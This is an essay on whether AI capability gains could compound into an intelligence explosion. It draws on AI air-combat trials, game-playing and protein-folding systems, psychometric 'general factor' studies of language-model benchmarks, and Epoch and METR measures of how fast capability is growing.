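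More labour is different from greater ability. Falling costs might let a company replace one AI engineer with a thousand copies. Together they could test many more designs, but they might all fail at a problem too hard for the original. Efficiency gains can also leave a system just as narrow. An air combat program with four flight controls would still have only those four if it ran on a thousandth of the computing power.

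An explosion in efficiency could still lead to an explosion in intelligence if the additional research produced more capable designs, but the efficiency models do not test that assumption. Research labour also need not grow without limit to have large effects. Ord points out that if AI made progress ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring the advances that take a decade at the human pace.

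## Specialised systems that surpassed humans

Air combat programs are a good case study of single-task systems because several teams have tried different methods over about a decade, first in simulators and then in real aircraft.

### Air combat in simulators

ALPHA, a program by Nick Ernest, a doctoral graduate of the University of Cincinnati, was an early success. In October 2015 Gene Lee, a retired US Air Force colonel who had flown against computer opponents since the early 1980s, fought it in a simulator. According to New Atlas, ALPHA shot Lee down repeatedly, and he could not shoot it down once. It kept beating Lee and other pilots even when its aircraft were slower and its weapons weaker.

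ALPHA uses a method called a genetic fuzzy tree. As Discover explains, it breaks a large decision involving hundreds of factors into small ones. These follow fuzzy rules, which use degrees (a missile can be "fairly close") instead of sharp thresholds. A genetic algorithm tunes the rules by keeping and recombining the versions that fight best. The finished program needed very little computing power. New Atlas mentions a $500 computer, and DSIAC's *Genetic Fuzzy Tree AI Beats Tactical Experts in Combat Simulations* (2016) mentions a $35 one.

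Ernest did not claim that ALPHA had general intelligence. He told WVXU, a Cincinnati radio station, that it was "just a very high-tech controller for a very specific problem". The simulator may also have made ALPHA look better than it was, since AVweb's *Artificial Intelligence Outflies A Fighter Pilot* lists more realistic models of aerodynamics and sensors among the developers' future plans.

In DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, the leading programs were trained to fly by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and shifts towards those that earn more reward. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the contest from the organisers' side. Eight teams started in September 2019, and after four months the best programs were flying recognisable fighter manoeuvres.

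The organisers gave the teams practice opponents of increasing difficulty. The easiest flew straight and level at a fixed speed, and the hardest had learned by self-play. In self-play, the newest version of a program fights stored copies of older versions, and meets the stronger ones more often. Once the newest version wins a large enough share of its fights, a copy of it is added to the collection and training continues. The simulator ran much faster than real time, so a program could complete a great many fights.

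Falco, built by the small company Heron Systems, won the contest. The Center for Public Integrity reported that it had 213 kills and 16 deaths against other programs. The human pilot it beat, a graduate of the US Air Force's advanced course for F-16 instructors, never fired a shot in their five fights. In the last one, he survived the opening passes by flying evasively but still lost. Lockheed Martin's program, which lost the final to Falco by 16 kills to 4, also beat a graduate of that course 5–0, according to Pope and colleagues, so two separately designed programs reached this level in the same contest.

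Several conditions helped them:

- Each program knew the exact position, speed and attitude of both aircraft, with no sensor error. The organisers themselves call this unrealistic.
- Lockheed's program adjusted its controls 50 times per simulated second.
- Nobody had to hit anything with a bullet. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a cone two degrees wide, between 500 and 3,000 feet ahead of its nose. This rule rewards very precise pointing.
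- Falco won largely with head-on gun attacks, which GTRI, a research institute that entered the contest, describes as difficult and not typical of fighter pilots.
- The pilot wore a virtual-reality headset and used a joystick, and fighter pilots don't usually train that way.

The programs' advantages were information, precision and speed of correction. A machine does not suffer from the acceleration of a tight turn, which matters in a real aircraft but cannot explain the score here, because the human pilot was sitting in a room and felt no acceleration.

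Their skill also depended closely on the simulator. When Pope and colleagues ran the same network on a different type of graphics processor, its outputs changed by about a millionth. At 50 commands a second, these rounding differences built up until the program lost some fights it would otherwise have won, though a difference that small would not make an experienced pilot worse. The team had to retrain the program with lower-precision numbers.

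### Air combat in real aircraft

DARPA then moved learned programs to the X-62A, a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft. The programs first flew it in December 2022, using simulated weapons against simulated opponents. The tests had no major problems, but DARPA (2023) acknowledged that some results differed from those in simulation. Testers made 21 flights by September 2023, including what DefenseScoop (2024) calls "nose-to-nose" dogfights against a human pilot in an F-16. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes these dogfights as the first such tests in the air.

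Officials told Breaking Defense (2024) that the AI agents "performed well in general" in the dogfights, but withheld the win–loss ratio on national security grounds. Safety pilots sat in the cockpit, and AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* says they never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights. Because people were on board, the aircraft could not use the higher acceleration that a machine can tolerate.

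The flights are good evidence that the skill carried over from the simulator well enough to be safe, but weak evidence that it remained superhuman. The move to real aircraft was also slower than progress in the simulator, where Falco improved over nine months. Another three years passed before a learned program fought a crewed F-16 in the air.

More recent trials have tested combat beyond visual range, in which pilots rely on sensors and fire missiles at opponents they cannot see. In May and June 2025, Centaur, an agent from the German company Helsing, flew a Swedish Gripen E fighter. It learned by reinforcement learning, and GovConExec cites Helsing's figure of more than 500,000 flight hours of experience. On the third flight it faced a crewed Gripen D. TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) reports that Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft and told the pilot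 when to fire. A radar aircraft gave both sides extra data, but the testers cut off command data in some scenarios to see how the agent coped. Saab, which makes the Gripen, gave no score. Its chief innovation officer, a test pilot, said that some pilots would still have a chance against such an opponent but that this would "change fast".

In April 2026 the X-62A made 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a T-38 jet in eight flights. The agent used live data from an infrared sensor, whereas earlier tests had relied more on simulated information about the target (Ryan, 2026, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*). It therefore had less help than the programs of 2020. By July an AI agent was also flying a converted F-16 from the ordinary fleet, with a pilot on board who could take control by flipping a switch.

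In September 2026, Helsing's Centaur beat real pilots several times in simulated combat (n-tv, *Helsings Drohnenjet düpiert in Simulation menschliche Piloten*, 2026). This was not a neutral test, because Helsing had staged the event as a demonstration for Germany's digital minister, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Helsing-Drohnenjet schlägt im Simulator echte Piloten* (2026). In November, Singsit's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* (2026) reported that Saab had flown its own AI agent. AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026) adds that Saab has trained its agents for a variety of air combat tasks. These go beyond gun duels but are all part of a fighter pilot's job.

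| Trial | Setting | Human opponent | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALPHA, 2015 | Simulator | Retired colonel | No kills for the human |
| AlphaDogfight, 2020 | Simulator | F-16 instructor-course graduate | 5–0 to Falco |
| X-62A, 2023 | Real aircraft | Crewed F-16 | Withheld |
| Centaur, 2025 | Real aircraft | Crewed Gripen D | No score |
| Centaur, 2026 | Simulator | Several pilots | Several wins for Centaur |

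All the published victories come from simulators. Within visual range, the lack of published victories in real aircraft may now be due mainly to secrecy, since Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* (2026) describes AI mock dogfights as routine. At longer range, AI's ability is still uncertain. A DARPA programme manager said in DARPA (2026) that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI would perform in the confusion of modern warfare, and how far people could trust it there.

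### Chess, Go, poker, drones and proteins

How long machines took to surpass humans at a task depends heavily on where one starts counting. In 1967 Mac Hack, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, entered human chess tournaments and played at the level of an ordinary club member. Thirty years later, in 1997, Deep Blue, which could play only chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. It examined about 200 million positions a second and used chess knowledge that its engineers had built in with the help of grandmasters.

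Go programs date from the late 1960s and stayed weak for decades. They reached strong amateur level around 2010, after programmers began to judge positions by playing out many random continuations. AlphaGo beat the European champion 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, 4–1 in March 2016. The win over Lee came nearly fifty years after the first programs, about six years after programs reached strong amateur level, and five months after the first victory over a professional. AlphaGo could not place its own stones, so a member of the team placed them.

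Researchers at the University of Alberta had been building poker programs since the 1990s. In 2015 Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, lost to four professionals over 80,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Its successor, Libratus, beat four professionals over 120,000 hands in January 2017, twenty months later. Libratus could play against only one opponent at a time. Pluribus, which followed in 2019, could play against five and was trained in eight days on a single server. It searched for a strategy that would be hard to beat and did not adapt to its opponents' habits, so it would not have won as much as possible from a poor player.

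Drone racing is closer to air combat because the machine has to act in the physical world. At a 2019 contest, the best autonomous drone took about twice as long as a human professional to complete the course. In June 2022 Swift, an autonomous system from the University of Zurich, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Its controller needed less than an hour of training in simulation, and the researchers used data from real flights to correct the simulator's errors. Swift used only its own camera and motion sensors. But it knew the track in advance, could not recover from a crash as the human pilots sometimes did, and needed lighting similar to the conditions in which it had learned to recognise the gates.

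In protein folding, the task is to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. There is no human champion for comparison, so predictions are judged against laboratory measurements, which may take months or years. Every two years, teams compete to predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. On the hardest group of proteins, the best entry scored about 40 out of 100 in 2016. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold then achieved the best scores in the next two contests, about 60 in 2018 and 87 in 2020. Its median score over all the proteins in the 2020 contest was about 92, and scientists regard anything above 90 as roughly equal to an experimental result. AlphaFold predicted a protein's final shape but not how it folds, and it was poor at predicting how a single mutation would alter a protein.

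### What the fast cases share

The game programs and the racing drone all had a clear score, a simulation that took little compute to run, and rules that stayed the same. The score shows which of two attempts was better during training, and the simulation supplies far more attempts than a person could make in a lifetime. Because the rules don't change, what worked in training will still work in the contest. DeMay and colleagues give much the same reasons why reinforcement learning suited simulated dogfights, where the rules were fixed and easy to translate into rewards.

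AlphaFold shows that experimental data can replace a simulation. It learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over roughly half a century. Its final progress was fast because the slow work of measuring those structures was already done.

Research on automated air combat also began long before the AlphaDogfight Trials. Pope and colleagues trace it back to the 1950s, and ALPHA had already beaten an expert in a different simulator. The nine months therefore measure how quickly well-equipped teams could apply existing methods to a new simulator, not how long the field took to get from novice to expert.

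A list of famous victories is also a biased sample. Suppose developers attempt a hundred tasks, ten of them have the features above, and performance on those ten goes from amateur to superhuman within two years. Histories of AI will describe those ten. A reader who extrapolates from the ten will overestimate how fast performance on the other ninety is improving, however much they know about those ten tasks.

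Driving is one of the slower cases. In 2004 DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles across 240 kilometres of desert, and the best entrant covered less than 12. Five vehicles finished the following year's race. Despite this early progress, Waymo did not open a fully driverless taxi service to the public until 2020, in part of Phoenix. A driving system has to handle other people's behaviour and very rare events, which are hard to simulate faithfully, and it cannot learn from a million real crashes.

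The fast cases show that human expert level is not a natural barrier, since performance in these tasks went past it, sometimes within days. But because of the selection effect, they give little information about how many tasks will behave this way.

### Feedback and the limits of expertise

Research on human experts helps to explain which tasks these are. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, treats capability as the ability to predict which actions will best further one's goals, and to learn this from little data. Human experts make these predictions mainly by recognition. They have met so many similar situations that they see at once what matters and what to do. When a situation is unfamiliar, they mentally simulate how it arose and what each action would lead to.

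Sotala describes a fire officer who ordered his crew out of a house shortly before the floor collapsed. He did not know that there was a fire in the basement, but the room was too hot and too quiet for an ordinary kitchen fire, and water had little effect. The officer at first attributed his decision to extra-sensory perception. Sotala's explanation is that the officer had automatically compared the scene with the many fires he knew.

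Practice produces this kind of skill only when it comes with good feedback. Sotala reproduces the psychologist James Shanteau's list of professions in which experts perform well or badly. The good performers include chess masters, test pilots and weather forecasters, and the bad ones include stock brokers, intelligence analysts, parole officers and people who select staff. Weather forecasters face the same kind of problem every day and soon find out whether they were right. A parole officer may wait years to find out, and never learns how the people kept in prison would have behaved if released.

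Chess and flying, where machines have improved quickly, are on the good side of the list. This supports the view that fast improvement depends on the task as well as on the machine. An AI system that selects staff would also lack prompt feedback, although it could learn from many more cases than one person sees in a career. Its lead over people might be large, but we could not infer its size from chess.

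Prediction also has limits, because small measurement errors grow over time. For many systems, each extension of a forecast therefore needs exponentially more measurements. Weather is the standard example, and human societies may be another. Sotala accepts these limits but argues that people are not close to them, and concludes that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence through better recognition and simulation.

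Game programs allow a rough check on both of these routes. Deep Blue relied mostly on simulation, searching through a huge number of possible moves. AlphaGo's later versions combined search with a neural network that recognised promising positions. When DeepMind tested the network of AlphaGo Zero, described below, without any search, it reached professional level through recognition alone, playing about as well as the version that had beaten the European champion. With search, it was far stronger than any human. But a Go program can simulate perfectly because it has the exact rules, whereas a simulation of a war or a company would be uncertain.

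A game-playing program can achieve superhuman average results against normal opponents and still play some positions worse than a beginner. In 2022 researchers trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a freely available Go program that plays far above the human level. The new program eventually won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, although human amateurs could easily beat the new program. It won mainly by making KataGo misjudge a group of stones that formed a ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned this method and won 14 of 15 games in 2023. Such positions were very rare in KataGo's training because good players do not normally create them.

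### From AlphaGo to MuZero

DeepMind made its training method steadily more general in the systems that followed AlphaGo. AlphaGo first learned to imitate strong human players from about 30 million positions, then improved by playing against itself. Its designers also gave it some board features that Go players consider important.

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, started from the rules and random play. Its single neural network took in a board position and estimated a probability for each move and who would win. A search used these estimates to look ahead and usually found better moves than the network had suggested. Training then adjusted the network to predict the search's choices and the eventual winner, which improved the next search. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to nil.

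Two months later, AlphaZero applied almost the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. It overtook Stockfish, then a leading chess program, after four hours of training. In 2019, MuZero replaced the game simulator used for search with a model it learned itself. The model predicted only what was needed to choose actions, namely the reward, the likely outcome and the promising moves. MuZero could therefore learn Atari video games without being given their rules.

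| System | Knowledge that people supplied | Games the method mastered | Games each trained system could play |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Rules, human games, chosen features | Go | 1 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Rules | Go | 1 |
| AlphaZero | Rules | Go, chess, shogi | 1 |
| MuZero | Currently legal moves, rewards and results | Go, chess, shogi, most of 57 Atari games | 1 |

The last column is the same in every row. DeepMind used one training method for chess, shogi and Go, but trained a separate network for each game. The AlphaZero network that beat Stockfish at chess therefore could not play Go, and nothing it had learned about chess helped another network learn shogi.

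People also made the method more general. As with the air combat programs, self-play improved each system's play but not the method that trained it.

The improvement is mixed by Chollet's standard, which credits a system for learning from little experience. The later methods needed less built-in knowledge, which counts in their favour. But AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess during its nine hours of training, about 240 times the 182,500 that a person would play at ten games a day for fifty years. AlphaZero learned very slowly per game, and its training took only hours because the computers were fast. Where each attempt takes a day in a laboratory, the amount learned per attempt determines the pace.

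The method's generality also had limits. MuZero scored zero in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player must complete a long series of moves before earning any points, so the game's clear scoring gave it little to learn from.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky and Hanson had debated the intelligence explosion since 2008, and in October 2017 they disagreed about what AlphaGo Zero added to the evidence. Hanson had argued that an AI system's overall design, which he called its architecture, matters less than a large stock of knowledge and specialised components. He expected many firms to develop these, so no single project would pull far ahead of the rest of the world.

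Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero counted against this. Human players had accumulated centuries of knowledge about Go. DeepMind discarded all of it, simplified the design, and produced a stronger player in three days, without needing parts from a broad market of suppliers. Yudkowsky also stressed that in about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being so superhuman that the contest was no longer interesting. This had happened without any AI system improving its own design.

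He anticipated the objection that Go is a closed system in which a program can learn by playing itself. He answered that people had the same rules and still needed centuries to learn the game. The objection relies on assuming that the wider world contains vital facts that are slow to learn and that machines could not quickly absorb from people. He considered this assumption dangerous.

Hanson replied that the dispute was about breadth. He agreed that an economy based on AI could grow faster than today's, but doubted that one small system could outgrow everyone else combined across a range of tasks as wide as the world economy. Computer science already had many simple, general tools with superhuman performance, such as methods for sorting lists and fitting lines to data, and he welcomed AlphaGo Zero as another. But programmers solve most real problems with complicated combinations of tools,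 and their main difficulty is managing the detail. He expected broad ability to need many more tools and a great deal of detail, so he considered one more tool little evidence either way.

Hanson is right that a victory at Go is weak evidence about how many tools a broad system needs. If Go needs only one tool, the victory would have been just as likely whether a broad system needed one or a thousand. Yudkowsky's point about human knowledge holds for Go, but Go is an unusually favourable test of it, because all the knowledge in the Go literature follows from the rules and a program can rediscover it by playing. Self-play cannot reveal the side effects of a drug. AlphaFold is a better test of the role of accumulated knowledge, and it could not have worked without the decades of laboratory measurements.

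Yudkowsky suggested that machines could take in recorded human knowledge quickly, which may answer Hanson's objection about the wider world. Hanson wrote that the best evidence would come from the complexity of strong, broad systems once they existed, and estimated that human-level ones might be centuries away at past rates of progress. That estimate now looks far too long. Today's language models favour Yudkowsky on architecture, because they handle a very wide range of tasks with one fairly simple kind of network. But they learned from an enormous stock of human writing, which favours Hanson on content.

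## Whether test scores rise together, and how fast

Language models, unlike a program that plays only Go, can show whether different abilities improve together, because the same model can be tested on law, algebra, programming and common sense. Some researchers have asked whether a model that does well on one test tends to do well on the others, and some have asked how fast the scores rise. These are separate questions, because two scores can be perfectly correlated even if one rises ten times as fast as the other.

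### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests had little in common. He proposed that a single variable, *g* or general intelligence, explained this. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), one factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in scores between people.

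The analysis starts from the correlations between every pair of tests. It then looks for the weighted total of the scores that captures as much of the variance as possible. This total is called the first principal component. If there are *K* tests and every pair has the same correlation *r*, its share of the variance is

(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)/*K*

If five tests are uncorrelated, their total accounts for 20 per cent of the variation in scores, no more than any one test would alone. If the tests all correlate at 0.5, the figure is 60 per cent for five tests and 54 per cent for twelve. A shorter list of tests gives a higher percentage for the same correlations, so percentages from different studies are hard to compare.

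Factor analysis is a related method that first sets aside the variation unique to each test, including variation due to luck. A test's "loading" is its correlation with the factor, and the squared loading is the share of the test's variance that the factor explains.

A general factor summarises correlations between test scores, so finding one does not show that the mind has a single general ability. Godfrey Thomson made this objection in 1916. Suppose there are 100 small, independent skills and each test draws on 50 of them at random. Any two tests share about 25 skills, so their scores correlate at about 0.5. Five such tests produce a general factor that accounts for about 60 per cent of the variance in scores, which is at the top of the human range, even though none of the 100 skills is general.

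### The general factor in language models

Studies of language models compare scores across models instead of people. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two early studies. In one of them, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks. They found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks and concluded that three factors best described the scores: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning.

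Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample of 591 models and 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and a single factor had an average loading of 0.81, accounting for about 66 per cent of the variance. Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, needed several components to describe about 100 models, but the first explained nearly 80 per cent of the variance.

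Later studies mostly agree. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found that one factor fitted the scores on a public leaderboard, although some tests remained correlated after accounting for it. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found one factor in the scores of 156 models on ten tests. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models on 14 tests, but only 19 had complete results on the five main tests. Those five covered general knowledge (MMLU), school arithmetic problems (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), writing short programs (HumanEval) and graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond).

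| Study | Models | Tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three correlated factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | One factor, 66% of variance |
| Ruan and colleagues | about 100 | several | First component, nearly 80% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One factor, 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component, 90% |

The one-factor and three-factor findings conflict less than they seem to. Burnell and colleagues' comprehension factor correlated at 0.43 with language modelling and 0.51 with reasoning. When psychologists find such correlations among people's abilities, they often place a general factor above the narrower ones, and one could do the same here.

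### What the shared factor may reflect

Part of the correlation comes from the passage of time. If two teams work separately on a model's French and its chess, and each raises its score by 20 points a year, the two scores will correlate perfectly across the yearly versions of the model, although neither skill has helped the other. Krakauer corrected for this by fitting a straight line to each test's scores over time and analysing how far each model lay above or below it. The first component's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent, but all ten correlations were still positive, so time explains only some of the pattern.

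Model size is another likely cause, and correcting for release date does not remove its effect, because companies release large and small models in the same month. In Burnell and colleagues' data, comprehension correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Ruan and colleagues found that the components they identified rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used in training, within a family of similarly trained models. The general factor therefore seems to largely measure how much a developer put into training.

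The factor is still relevant to an intelligence explosion. If spending more on one training process raises every score, a forecaster can expect broad improvement without knowing whether the model has a single mental capacity. But the forecast depends on developers continuing to improve models this way. If they train particular skills instead, the correlations may weaken.

Krakauer thinks this has begun. On four tests, the first component explained 92 per cent of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 per cent among those from the next six months, and 64 per cent among those since September 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared. But the last group contains only four models, which Krakauer accepts is too few to confirm the change. With the averages subtracted, the scores of four models can vary in at most three independent directions, so the first component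 must explain at least a third of the variance even if the tests are unrelated, and will usually explain much more.

He also reports signs of specialisation underneath the general factor. After he removed the factor from the five main tests, seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Most of this is a mathematical consequence of removing the factor. The five tests have almost equal weights in it, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average from its scores. The remainders must then add up to about zero, and five equally variable quantities that add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25. The differences between pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate science were still positively correlated (0.59), as were school arithmetic and short programs (0.53), while school arithmetic and graduate science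 had a correlation of −0.80.

Shared training data could produce a general factor in the way Thomson described. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and a larger collection contains more law, algebra and programming. For this reason, Ilić and Gignac thought their factor might reflect achievement more than intelligence. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, so by his definition high scores on many tests are evidence of many skills but not of intelligence.

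The choice of tests also affects the result. Most tests in these studies are written questions that a computer can mark. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that psychologists use to examine specific mental functions, and gave them in several formats to ten recent models. In one test, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes already known to be empty. Eleven people, relying on memory, averaged 0.90 out of 1 across all versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on the easy version with images, although it could look back at every earlier move. GPT-5 scored 0.63 on image versions, and 0.99 when the researchers added a written description of the same information.

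On the text versions of all three tests, the best models matched or exceeded people, so written tests alone would not have revealed the weakness with images. Even among standard tests, scores on some pairs are nearly unrelated. In Krakauer's data, scores on short programs and on a harder version of the general knowledge test had a correlation of only 0.04.

A test that every model fails, or on which every model gets full marks, drops out of the analysis because there are no differences to explain. The choice of models also affects the result. These samples contain language models trained to be broadly useful, and no programs like Falco or AlphaZero. Adding a few hundred specialists, each excellent at one task and hopeless at the rest, would greatly weaken the general factor. The studies show that abilities are correlated in systems that developers build to be general, but they cannot show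 whether a system needs general ability to be very good at one thing.

They also tell us nothing about speed, because the analysis first converts every test to a common spread. In Krakauer's data, scores in competition mathematics rose by 34 percentage points a year and scores in general knowledge by 9. After conversion that difference is gone. (Some of it was due to the general knowledge test running out of room at the top.)

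### One scale for models and tests

Measuring speed over several years is difficult because tests wear out. A test that was hard for models in 2022 may be too easy to separate models in 2026, and nobody gave the newer test to the older models. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by estimating the capability of every model and the difficulty of every test together. In their method a model's expected score is

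1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. If *a* is 0.2, a model 5 points above the difficulty scores 73 per cent, one 10 points above scores 88 per cent, and one 20 points above scores 98 per cent.

Models that were tested on more than one benchmark link those benchmarks together. If an old model was tested on A and B and a new model on B and C, their results on B connect all three. Genewein and colleagues consider this a sound basis for extrapolating capability. They also cite Ho and colleagues' estimate that better algorithms make training about six times as efficient each year.

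The research group Epoch AI uses the method for its *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The first five scores below come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and the last from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

| Date | Leading model | Score | Points per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
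| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 118.6 | – |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 | 7 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 132.3 | 5 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.3 | 18 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 13 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | about 20 |

The rates for single rows are rough. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score, for instance, has an uncertainty range of 125 to 134, and Epoch has since changed its statistical model (Barry 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). But the overall acceleration is clear. Epoch estimates that the best score began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024. Claude Fable 5.2 also scored above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

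Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the finding held across four measures. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and compared how well they predicted the rest. Three of the measures accelerated: the index, time horizons and a combined mathematics score. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, fitted best. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so it is unclear from these data whether growth is hyperbolic.

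The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts, without external tools, to submit working code for an unusual machine-learning problem. Epoch suggests that progress did not accelerate because developers had not trained their models for such conditions, but notes that only a year of the data predates the reasoning models. The three measures that showed acceleration focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and developers have concentrated their training. Epoch therefore warns that the acceleration may not extend to tasks that are harder to check.

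As with Elo ratings, a straight line on the index means that the odds of success grow exponentially. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has constant-size units like degrees Celsius, so neither the index nor the odds measures how much more capable a model has become. The finding of acceleration is safer than any claim about its size, but both depend on the scale.

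Using a single number for capability also means assuming that test scores rise together. If one model is strong at mathematics and weak with images, and another is the reverse, the number may be the same for both and be a poor predictor of their scores on half the tests.

### Time horizons

Time horizons are a more concrete measure. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed human experts on software and research tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. They fitted a curve relating each model's chance of success to the time a task takes a person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50 per cent. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the longest horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Kwa and colleagues attributed the rise mainly to models becoming more reliable and better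 at recovering from mistakes, along with improvements in reasoning and tool use.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Models usually finish them much faster. A model with that horizon does not have a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page kept up to date by the non-profit where Kwa and colleagues work, reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The model's abilities were therefore uneven even among software tasks of similar length.

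The horizon also falls steeply if one asks for more reliability. On METR's software tasks, each doubling of length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours would then reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about three hours, and 99 per cent only on tasks of about five minutes. (The last figure extends the curve well beyond what METR can measure accurately.)

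In January 2026 METR enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shows how much the choice of tasks affects the results. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The estimated doubling time for the period since the start of 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raises the implied growth in the horizon from about tenfold a year to about seventeenfold.

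The best models have since become too capable for these tasks to measure well. Only 31 of the 228 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. If a model succeeds at nearly everything, the task length at which it would succeed half the time has to be extrapolated beyond the longest tasks. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. This limit comes from the test, and is separate from the argument that a perfectly reliable system would have an infinite horizon.

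METR responded in November with longer and more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks resemble parts of AI research that cannot be checked quickly and reliably, such as choosing what to study.

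The speed of growth also differs between domains. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks and data on Tesla's self-driving software.

| Kind of task | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | about 3 months | 16-fold |
| Software and research tasks | about 4 months | 8-fold |
| Tesla self-driving | about 20 months | 1.5-fold |

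In March 2025 the best horizon for operating a computer through its screen was around fifty times shorter than for software and mathematics, but it was growing about as fast. A fiftyfold gap is between five and six doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was about two years behind. If that lag stays constant, computer use will reach any given level about two years after software and mathematics, whereas a slow-growing ability such as driving falls further behind every year.

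METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. This is some evidence for broad improvement, but the sample is biased in AI's favour. Benchmarks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train for, and people may choose to build them where they expect progress soon. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks mostly leave out. The comparison with driving also uses a separate system from a different company, so it is weaker evidence about how unevenly one model's abilities grow.

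Ordinary work seems to be harder for AI than benchmarks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures from OpenAI and Google on tasks their own staff gave to AI. Extending the benchmark trend gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 per cent success for the best models of September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so those are about 12 and 9 minutes.

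The gap is large enough to matter, but it probably overstates the difference in ability, because staff sometimes hand over tasks that are badly specified or impossible. If more than a fifth of short tasks were like this, even a perfect system would have no 80 per cent horizon.

### Prediction and later training

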